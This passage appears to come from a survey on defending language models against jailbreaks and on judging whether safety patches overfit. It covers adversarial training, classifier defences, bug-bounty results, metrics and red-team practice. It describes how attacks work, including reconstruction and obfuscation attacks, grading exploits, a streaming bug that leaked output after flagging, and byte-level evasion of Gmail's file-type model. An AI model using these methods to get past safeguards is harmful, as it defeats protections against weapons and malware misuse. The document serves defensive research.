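Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, tried adversarial training on a chat model, using GCG, the gradient search that produces noise strings. GCG took about 20 minutes to write one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, which is far too slow to start afresh at every training step. Their method, R2D2, therefore keeps a pool of 180 attacks and goes on improving them as the model changes. At each of 500 steps, it draws eight attacks from the pool, runs five rounds of GCG on them against the current model, and then adjusts the model to reduce two losses:

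away loss = −log(1 − *p*(compliant opening | attack))

toward loss = −log *p*(refusal | attack)

The first loss makes GCG's target less probable, and the second makes a fixed refusal more probable. A third loss, from ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful. Every 50 steps, the method replaces a fifth of the pool of attacks so that they don't become too similar.

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model made from the same base without R2D2. The table gives attack success rates on 400 harmful requests for both models and for Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained with safety data and human red teaming.

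| Attack | Zephyr 7B | Mistral 7B with R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 blocked nearly all of the attacks it was trained on but did little against the fluent prompts of PAIR and TAP. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that a developer may have to train on several kinds of attack.

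Most of the drop for human-written jailbreaks, from 66.0% to 13.6%, could have come from teaching Zephyr to refuse, which doesn't require a search. Zephyr had hardly learned to refuse beforehand. On the 200 most typical requests, it complied 83.0% of the time when asked plainly and 83.4% of the time when a human-written jailbreak was added, so the jailbreaks made almost no difference. With R2D2, the two rates were 1.0% and 5.2%.

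The patch also reversed the ranking of the models. The model with R2D2 is much safer than Llama 2 against GCG, but much less safe against every other attack in the table, including the human-written jailbreaks. A developer that tests a model with the same search used to train it can't rely on the results even to rank models by safety.

### Widening the range of attacks

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied what a developer can do after seeing one successful example of each of six kinds of attack, including PAIR, ciphers, and conversations that escalate gradually. A language model summarised the strategy behind each example and applied it to other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per kind. The researchers trained a filter on these variants and on harmless messages to read the user's message before the chat model does.

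They tested the filter on new attacks of the same six kinds and on altered versions. The cipher attacks used in training, for example, relied on a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, while the altered ones used Morse code. The altered PAIR attacks added misspellings, random characters and translated words. Averaged over three chat models, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on the same kinds of attack and by 93.6% on the altered ones. At those rates, an attack that succeeded half the time before the patch would succeed 0.2% of the time afterwards in its original form and 3.2% in its altered form.

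The variants were responsible for much of this. The average success rate over both test sets was 12% when the researchers trained the filter on the original examples alone, and about 1.3% when they included the variants. They repeated the original examples until both training sets were the same size, so the amount of training data doesn't explain the difference.

They also had a language model write text-matching rules to block the attacks. With one example of each kind of attack, these rules reduced attack success more than 15-fold on the same kinds. But such rules are easy to evade by rewording an attack, and they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the trained filter did.

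None of the test attacks belonged to a seventh kind, so the experiment shows only that the filter can handle variations on attacks it has seen. The approach also depends on noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues point out that this may be too late if a single answer can cause great harm, and that the approach suits cases where an attacker has to use the jailbreak for a long time.

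*WILDTEAMING at Scale* used a much wider range of attacks. With the thousands of tactics they had mined from users' chats, the researchers built WildJailbreak, a set of about 262,000 training examples in four parts:

- 50,050 plain harmful requests;
- 50,050 plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about killing bacteria in raw fish;
- 82,728 jailbreaks, made by rewriting harmful requests with two to seven of the users' tactics;
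- 78,706 harmless requests rewritten in the same jailbreak style.

The training data pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with answers that comply. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples plus 50,000 from each part, then repeated the training with some parts left out. They tested the resulting models on 2,000 held-out WildJailbreak attacks and on jailbreaks that people had posted online, taken from the *Do Anything Now* study.

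| Safety data added | Held-out WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Posted jailbreaks that succeeded | Plain harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless jailbreak-style requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% | 0.8% |
| Older public datasets | 67.7% | 27.3% | 66.0% | 0.4% |
| All four parts of WildJailbreak | 1.7% | 14.0% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Plain requests only | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
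| Jailbreak-style requests only | 2.5% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
| Harmful jailbreaks only | 1.0% | 44.3% | 32.1% | 54.8% |

With all four parts, the attack success rate fell from 71.0% to 1.7% on WildJailbreak's own held-out attacks and from 66.0% to 14.0% on the posted jailbreaks. So the patch also helped against attacks from another source, though these still worked about eight times as often as the held-out ones. General ability hardly changed.

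Training on the older public datasets, which included posted jailbreaks from the same source as the test, reduced the success rate of posted jailbreaks to 27.3% but made almost no difference to that of WildJailbreak's attacks. Overfitting therefore isn't limited to search-found failures, since a patch made from one collection of human-written jailbreaks can fail to stop attacks from another collection.

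The posted jailbreaks weren't entirely new to the model trained on WildJailbreak either, because some of that dataset's tactics came from the WildChat logs, where many users had pasted well-known jailbreaks such as "Do Anything Now".

### Harmless requests that look like attacks

The last row of the table shows that a patch can pass its own test for the wrong reason. A model trained only on harmful jailbreaks blocked 99% of the held-out ones, apparently because it had learned to refuse their style of writing. It also refused more than half the harmless requests in the same style, yet complied with about a third of plainly worded harmful requests and 44.3% of posted jailbreaks.

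Adding harmless requests in the jailbreak style to the training data reduced the success rate of posted jailbreaks from 44.3% to 16.0%, even though those examples teach the model to comply. A likely explanation is that when every jailbreak-style prompt in the training data is harmful, the model can learn to refuse based on style alone. When about half are harmless, the style no longer predicts harm, so the model has to learn to identify what the user is asking for. It can then do the same with jailbreaks written in other styles.

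The researchers didn't test this explanation directly. The model with harmless examples may also have had more safety training overall, which could account for part of the gain. Still, a developer who looked only at the held-out attacks would have chosen the worse patch, because its rate was 1.0% and the other's was 2.5%.

Including plain requests in the training also matters. A model trained without them complied with 20.8% of plain harmful requests, compared with 3.1% for a model trained on all four parts. Training on attacks alone can leave a model that complies with harmful requests even when they use no attack, and this is the failure an ordinary user is most likely to find.

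### Describing the harm instead of the attack

Another approach starts with a written description of what the system should block. Anthropic's version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), uses a list of rules, or constitution, with harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry.

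The rules become a classifier in four steps.

1. A language model with no refusal training writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase them, change the system prompt, and apply known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once.
3. An automated red-teaming program writes further attacks, including long ones and conversations with several turns.
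4. Anthropic trains one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs, adding ordinary harmless conversations to limit false alarms.

The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Because it scores the answer's content, it doesn't need to recognise the trick that produced it.

Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers that detect chemical weapons content on 5,681 jailbreak attempts, which used techniques and text transformations missing from step 2. The classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to below 5%. They also raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. Detection generally improved with more training data and more kinds of transformation, consistent with Peng and colleagues' results on variants.

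This is a better test of unseen attacks than most, but the same team designed both the classifiers and the attacks. The team also set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in its jailbreak dataset, which may have improved the result somewhat.

Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) report a similar pattern in *Teaching Claude Why*, which covers a model's own misbehaviour rather than its help for attackers. Training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test improved their results on that test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better. It cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on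 stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

If the reasons carried over because they apply to situations the examples didn't cover, they might carry over to jailbreaks too. But deciding how to act is different from dealing with a user who is trying to deceive the model, and the experiment doesn't show that principles would withstand a determined attacker.

### Which features help a patch carry over

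The patches that worked beyond their training data tend to have varied training attacks, harmless examples that resemble attacks, and a training target based on harm rather than wording. R2D2 had none of these. Its attacks all came from one search, its harmless examples were ordinary conversations, and its target was the probability of a particular opening phrase.

The evidence is strongest for variety, because Peng and colleagues kept the amount of data the same and changed only the variants. The evidence for harmless look-alikes comes mainly from one set of experiments on a single model from 2023. The evidence is weakest for the definition of harm. The text-matching rules carried over less well than the trained filter, but the two methods differ in many other ways. None of these studies ran a clean test, which would train the same classifier twice on equally varied attacks, once to recognise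 the attacks and once to recognise the harmful content.

The features also tend to occur together, so we can't tell from the success of Constitutional Classifiers how much each one contributed. These classifiers have all of the features, plus a large amount of training data and a capable underlying language model, and Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers did better.

Most of these tests also use "unseen" in a weak sense. The attack was usually missing from the training data, but the researchers knew about that type of attack when they designed the defence. The attacks that matter most are those that someone invents after studying the patch.

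### After attackers adapt

Anthropic has tested its classifiers against people who could do this. For the 2025 version, it invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 per report. The task was to find a universal jailbreak, in this case one that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model with no refusal training. About 183 people actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

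None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic couldn't have used it in a product. A filter that refused everything would have done even better in the contest. The later classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but they were not tested in the same contest.

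Many of the best attacks exploited the grading more than the classifiers. Some participants reworded a harmful question until it sounded harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points because of their length. Another apparent success came from a software error that let the model keep writing for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. The error was a real weakness of the system, but retraining the classifier would not have fixed it.

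Further testing found two more serious weaknesses. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through a harmless-looking document, such as computer code, and has the model put them together. In an obfuscation attack, the model answers in code words or metaphors that the output classifier can't interpret without seeing the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that two such attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that someone could find a version that reduces accuracy less.

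Anthropic switched to one classifier that checks the question and answer together, rather than training the old classifiers on examples of both attacks. The researchers used an existing input classifier for this without any special training. They then reduced the compute needed, first by adding a smaller classifier to screen the traffic, and then by replacing that smaller classifier with a probe on the model's own activations.

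Outside testers attacked each version, this time with eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of them with at least half the usual detail.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
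| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production version uses 3.5% as much compute as the separate classifiers, and it refused one in 2,000 requests during a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The evidence that the production version is also more robust is weaker, because it rests on a single vulnerability. If the production version had been as weak as the oldest one, and every query had the same chance of success, 198,000 queries would have uncovered 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but no more than one about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between rounds.

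The time testers spent is another indication. On the oldest system, they found four jailbreaks that answered all eight questions, and reported spending 27 hours on average. On the version with one classifier for the whole exchange, they found one, which took 100 hours. They found none on the two-classifier version during the bounty programme, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty can therefore make a system look stronger than it is against better attackers. The success of Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search described earlier, against Anthropic's classifiers also supports this.

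Cunningham and colleagues also tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, all from people whose attempts were not in the training data. This is a stricter test than setting aside random examples, because one person's attacks often resemble each other. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe and the external classifier were trained on the same kind of data but made different mistakes, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Varied detectors may therefore provide some of the benefit of varied training.

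### Fixing a weakness in Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes a failure that was found by automated search and then fixed in the deployed system. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify an attachment's file type and send the attachment to the right scanner. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as another file type, the PDF goes to a scanner that isn't designed for PDFs.

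Google had published Magika, the model Gmail was using, so the researchers could compute its gradients. They adapted GCG to change bytes in a file instead of tokens in a prompt, and limited it to bytes that could change without breaking the file. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. They also got a malicious PDF through Gmail's whole system, though they had to remove its file extension and evade some simpler checks.

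The obvious patch was adversarial training, so the researchers trained a private version of Magika on files altered by their own attack. This version resisted small changes, but attacks nearly always succeeded when they changed more bytes than the training examples had. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when the training files had up to 10 changed bytes, and below 90% when they had up to 15. Because Gmail handles so many files, the researchers considered even a small loss of accuracy unacceptable and dropped the idea.

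Another defense was to make the private model differ from the public one. Retraining it from a different random starting point reduced the success rate of attacks that changed 10 bytes from 90% to 35%. However, an attacker could regain much of the lost success by training several substitute models and finding changes that fooled all of them.

Google deployed a fix that scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally takes ten or more. The network can still learn to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes, but an attacker without the key can't build a close copy to test attacks on. Even after training 512 substitute models and changing 50 bytes, the researchers' attacks succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

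This patch removes the access that made the search easy, so its protection isn't limited to the files that the search found. It doesn't make the network itself more resistant to altered files. Someone who obtained the key and the weights could still run the original attack, and someone able to send Gmail enough test files might also be able to. Changing a large number of bytes at random can also still cause mistakes.

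It is harder to tell how much safer the fix made Gmail's users, because the researchers don't report whether less malware reached them afterward. They also don't describe any criminal using the weakness. They acknowledge that computed attacks are rarely the easiest option, although a public copy of the production model made this one unusually practical. They measured the difficulty of an attack by the number of bytes changed, but they acknowledge that a malware author can often change thousands with no extra effort.

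## Telling a patch that covers real risk from one that overfits

To work out how much safer a patch makes people, a developer needs three facts about each family of attacks: how often it succeeds in real use, how much harm a success does, and what share of the successes the patch prevents. Coverage combines them:

coverage = Σ (*f* × *s* × *r*) / Σ (*f* × *s*)

summed over families of attack. Here *f* is the number of real failures of that family before the patch, *s* is the average harm each one does, and *r* is the share of them that the patch stops. The top of the fraction is the harm removed, and the bottom is all the harm there was.

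Software security has a similar measure called coverage, which *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) defines as the share of exploited software flaws that an organisation has fixed. It counts every exploited flaw equally, regardless of severity. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines risk as likelihood combined with severity, so the formula above weights by both.

The benchmark also separates the hazard (the kind of harm) from the attack (the technique used to reach it). The families in the formula need the same separation, because a fix may work for only one hazard. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested leading models for the research organisation FAR.AI. Ten of their expert-built jailbreaks reliably got answers about biological weapons from Grok 4.3, but none did from the newer Grok 4.5. For chemical, nuclear, explosive and cyber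 threats, the number of jailbreaks that worked was about the same or higher on Grok 4.5.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A search finds two families of failure, and a developer patches both.

| Family | Share of failures the search found | Share of failures in real use | Share the patch stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd suffixes | 70% | 1% | 95% |
| Conversational | 30% | 99% | 10% |

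On a benchmark made from the search's findings, failures fall by 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10, or about 70%. In real use they fall by 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.10, or about 11%.

Now suppose that each suffix failure does 1,000 times as much harm as a conversational one. Coverage becomes

(0.01 × 1,000 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99)

which is about 87%. The same patch now looks excellent. If a suffix failure does only ten times the harm, coverage is 18%, and it passes 50% when the ratio reaches 88.

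A developer who doesn't know whether the ratio is nearer 10 or 1,000 therefore can't tell whether the patch removed most of the harm. Developers can estimate *f* for common failures from real traffic, but severity is largely a matter of judgment. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a single score hides the quantities that went into it, and recommend reporting compliance, severity and attack cost separately. The same warning applies to coverage, so developers should report coverage for several plausible severity ratios.

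Software engineers debated a version of this problem in the 1990s. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, distinguish debug testing, which looks for faults so that programmers can remove them, from operational testing, which samples inputs as users would supply them. In *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, they judge both by how reliable the program is after programmers have fixed every failure the tests found. By that standard, fixing many faults adds little if users would rarely have triggered them. But attackers deliberately look for faults that ordinary users would rarely trigger.

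### The case for defending against the strongest attacker

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that a defence must withstand the strongest attacker who knows how it works. In most machine learning, a model that overfits to familiar cases is still useful for those cases. They say security is different because real attacks will inevitably differ from the ones in the test.

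This is an objection to the value of *r* in the formula. A developer measures *r* with the attacks people used before the patch, but some of the people the patch blocks will try something else. In the example where suffix failures do 1,000 times the harm, coverage drops from 87% to 44% if half of the blocked suffix attackers get the same result through conversation, and to below 1% if all of them do.

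### The case for following what attackers do

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) define a company's exposure as the probability of an attack times its cost. They ask when it is worth replacing an ordinary model with a robust one, which is harder to fool but usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs, and that all mistakes cost the same. The robust model is then worth having only if

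*z* < *A* × *p*

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the company should accept a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. This limit leaves out the cost of training, which can be 100 to 1,000 times higher for a robust model. Raff and colleagues therefore advise most companies to use cheaper measures, such as requiring a credit card to sign up, or retraining often so that attacks stop working. They also recommend auditing random predictions to set an upper limit on *p*, the share of inputs that are attacks. If auditors check 3,000 predictions and find no attacks, *p* is probably below 0.1%, provided that they can recognise an attack.

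The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. If an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, then by the same equation robustness is worth a loss of up to 48 points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts. For a chatbot, the equivalent of losing accuracy is mostly refusing harmless requests.

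### How each side answers the other

Someone who holds the security view can reply that past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. EPSS, a widely used forecast in software security, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next month. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) looked at flaws that attackers later exploited and found that fewer than 20% had an EPSS estimate above 50% at any time before they entered a catalogue of known exploited flaws.

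The forecasts could still have been accurate. If 1,000 flaws each have a 5% chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit about 50 of them, though an accurate forecast would rate each at 5%. But a company that fixed only the flaws rated above 50% would have missed most of the ones attackers exploited.

The risk-management objection is that a worst-case standard doesn't help anyone decide what to fix first. Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences they tested, which gives a company with a limited budget little help in choosing among them. The researchers accept part of this point, saying that detectors can still help block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

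Raff and colleagues also concede that robust models are worthwhile when someone has already stolen a company's data or model, or when the company has to put the model on its customers' machines. Their example is an antivirus product from Cylance. Outsiders reverse-engineered it, found text that it treated as a sign of safe software, and added that text to malware.

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) take a position between the two, based on their attacks on Microsoft systems with millions of users. They found simple attacks more probable than sophisticated ones and just as hard to stop. They aim to raise the "work factor", the effort an attack takes, until attacking isn't worthwhile. Even attackers who knew a system fully seldom succeeded on the first try, so cutting them off after several suspicious inputs makes their work much harder.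 But Evtimov and colleagues also reject fixed benchmarks, because attackers adapt and retraining on each new attack turns into "whack-a-mole".

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) tries to estimate harm from the effort that attacks take. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red teamers try to get them answered. The developer plots how many requests each red teamer has gotten answered against the time spent, then adjusts the curve for measures such as account bans. The goal is to show that expected harm stays below a set threshold.

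This method uses skilled attackers, as the security view requires, and produces the kind of figure risk managers want. Its weakest step is inferring criminals' behaviour from the hours testers spend. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

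### What happens as attacks get cheaper

Both positions depend on what an attack costs, and AI is bringing that cost down. Timm and colleagues built 1,000 attacks by randomly combining 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking. In July 2026, finding a universal attack cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All of these attacks were static. Searches that adapt to a live target cost more but can work better on the strongest models.

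AI agents can also improve the search methods. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of existing attack programs and their results, and had them write new ones. Against an open safety model from OpenAI, the new programs succeeded on up to 80% of unseen requests about weapons of mass destruction, compared with at most 50% for more than 30 existing methods. The programs need the target's weights, so they don't directly threaten models whose weights only the developer holds. Real attackers have begun to automate too. One espionage group's agents rebuilt its malware until security products stopped flagging it.

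Easier attacks weaken the risk-management view's estimates more than its method. In 2023, Raff and colleagues dismissed many attacks because of the effort they took. That judgment needs updating, but their equation still works with a higher *p*. Easier search should make the most difference for models that resist simple tricks, because people who can already succeed with a polite request don't need it.

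On the security view, falling costs make it more realistic to assume a well-resourced attacker. But if determined attackers can eventually break any defence, a good defence differs from a bad one in how much it costs to break. Timm and colleagues found that this cost varied more than a hundredfold between models. A risk manager would also want to know this cost, so the same measurement becomes useful under both views.

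Those price differences also create a problem for the coverage formula. If a patch drives attackers to another company's weaker model, failures of the developer's own model fall, but the public may be no safer. The developer can measure the drop in failures from its own records, but not the effect on public safety.

On balance, the security view is more convincing for failures that could be catastrophic if an attacker succeeds even once, because people who want help causing that kind of harm have strong reasons to keep trying. How often a failure occurs in real use is the better guide for common failures that do limited damage and for failures that involve no attacker. The disagreement is hardest to settle for crimes such as fraud and hacking, where attackers are numerous, adapt quickly and care about cost.

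### Checks that expose overfitting

A developer can rarely calculate coverage exactly, but several tests can show that a patch is narrower than its benchmark score suggests.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test on a family of attacks left out of the training data | A patch that works only on the attacks used to build it | Attacks designed to get around the patch |
| Train on older attacks and test on newer ones | A patch that will soon be out of date | Sudden changes after the test period |
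| Attack the system again after the patch | Weaknesses the patch left open or created | How often anyone will exploit them |
| Replay real traffic | A patch for failures that hardly ever happen | Rare disasters, and users who change tactics |
| Send harmless requests | A patch that blocks too much | Whether the patch stops any attacks |

#### Leaving out a family

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets to measure how much an ordinary test overstates the performance of a detector of malicious prompts. The ordinary test holds back some prompts from each dataset, while a stricter one leaves out a whole dataset at a time. For a detector built on Llama 3.1 8B, AUC (the chance that the detector rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one) fell from 0.996 in the ordinary test to 0.912 in the stricter one. Across four models, the drop was between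 8.0 and 16.5 points.

One likely reason is that a detector can do well by learning which dataset a prompt came from. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, and a separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

A new dataset doesn't always contain a new kind of attack, and Fomin notes that the test is too easy when the datasets were built in similar ways. Leaving out a whole attack method can give much worse results. The detector that Piet and colleagues retrained every week caught 99.7% of jailbreaks written by people, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Among machine-made attacks that had produced harmful answers, it caught 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN. So a patch can also overfit to attacks written by people and miss those found by automated search.

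An attack's settings can matter too. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the best single configuration of PAIR, or of a cipher-based attack, fails on some requests where other configurations succeed. A developer who tests a patch only against the published configuration may leave the model vulnerable on those requests.

#### Splitting by date

Testing on later attacks better matches what a developer faces after release. It would have revealed the rise in missed jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues saw when they left their detector unchanged for nine months. But they assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, so the rise reflects ordinary change in what people post.

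Old and famous prompts are a particularly weak test of a patch. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public jailbreaks they used because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording. A developer who tests only the original wording may be measuring how well the system recognises that wording.

#### Attacking again

For this check, people or programs that know exactly how the patch works search for new failures in the patched system. Google DeepMind's paper recommends keeping these attackers separate from the people who built the fix, who may overlook the same failures when testing it as they did when building it. It also suggests giving the attackers extra advantages, such as looser safeguards, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than they do.

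A successful attack proves that the patch is incomplete, but if every attack fails, the developer knows only that these attackers couldn't break it with the time and money they had. Nasr and colleagues also warn against using their own attacks as a target for defences. Once a developer trains on those attacks, they become another fixed test set.

The results are more useful if they include the attacker's effort. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting the number of goals achieved against the number of requests made. Suppose an attack took five requests before a patch and takes 500 afterwards. The final attack success rate might be 100% both times, but the attacker now needs 100 times as many requests, which gives the provider far more chances to notice.

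#### Replaying traffic and counting false refusals

Replaying real conversations is the most direct way to check whether a patch reduces common failures, but Piet and colleagues could not test their detector on model providers' traffic because of privacy restrictions.

All these results need to be reported with a count of false refusals. Fomin found that a detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs. A detector from Protect AI flagged only 4.2% of harmless inputs but caught 8% of indirect prompt injections and none of the plainly harmful requests.

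Even a false-alarm rate of 4.2% would be far too high for a popular service. Suppose 100 of every million requests are jailbreaks. A filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would stop about 10,000 harmless requests to catch those 100, and one with a 0.1% rate would stop about 1,000.

The measured rate of false alarms also depends on which harmless requests are used in the test. When Fomin used a language model as the detector, with one version of its instructions it flagged 40.6% of prompts from a general collection and 91.1% of harmless emails from a test of prompt injection. A developer who tested it only on the general collection would have underestimated how much harmless email it would block.

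### How red teams decide what to test

These checks take time, data and the freedom to report bad news. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming for generative AI or work closely with it, including company staff, contractors and university researchers. The sample is small, and more than half had under a year of experience, so their answers may not describe the largest AI laboratories. But the answers show how an organisation can end up with patches that overfit.

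Few of the interviewees used research on users to decide which harms to look for. When Ren and colleagues asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague and varied answers, from teenagers to customers of the company's shopping platform. Without knowing who uses a system and how, a red team can't estimate how common or severe a failure would be. One contractor's firm recruited aggressive users to attack systems alongside its professionals, which at least brings in some of the tactics real people use.

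Automated tools played a small part in the interviewees' work. Eleven of them had high hopes for such tools but didn't rely on existing ones, which they described as inaccurate, weak or unsuited to their needs. Some used AI for narrower tasks. One tested a system by having ChatGPT rewrite scraped misinformation in many versions, and the rest of the team adopted the method.

Some interviewees worked from fixed lists. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. A developer could pass such a test by blocking the terms, even if the system still expressed the same ideas in other words. The expert's manager also discouraged trying attacks already documented online, assuming engineers would have fixed them, which left nobody checking whether the old fixes still worked.

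Timing and office politics made thorough fixes less likely. Eleven interviewees said red teaming began only after the software was built, when a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a delayed release. On the fifth day of one test, a manager hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. In another project, the testers got into the system behind a weather-prediction tool and paused its sensors. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and the organisation's leaders ordered the testers to stop the attacks.
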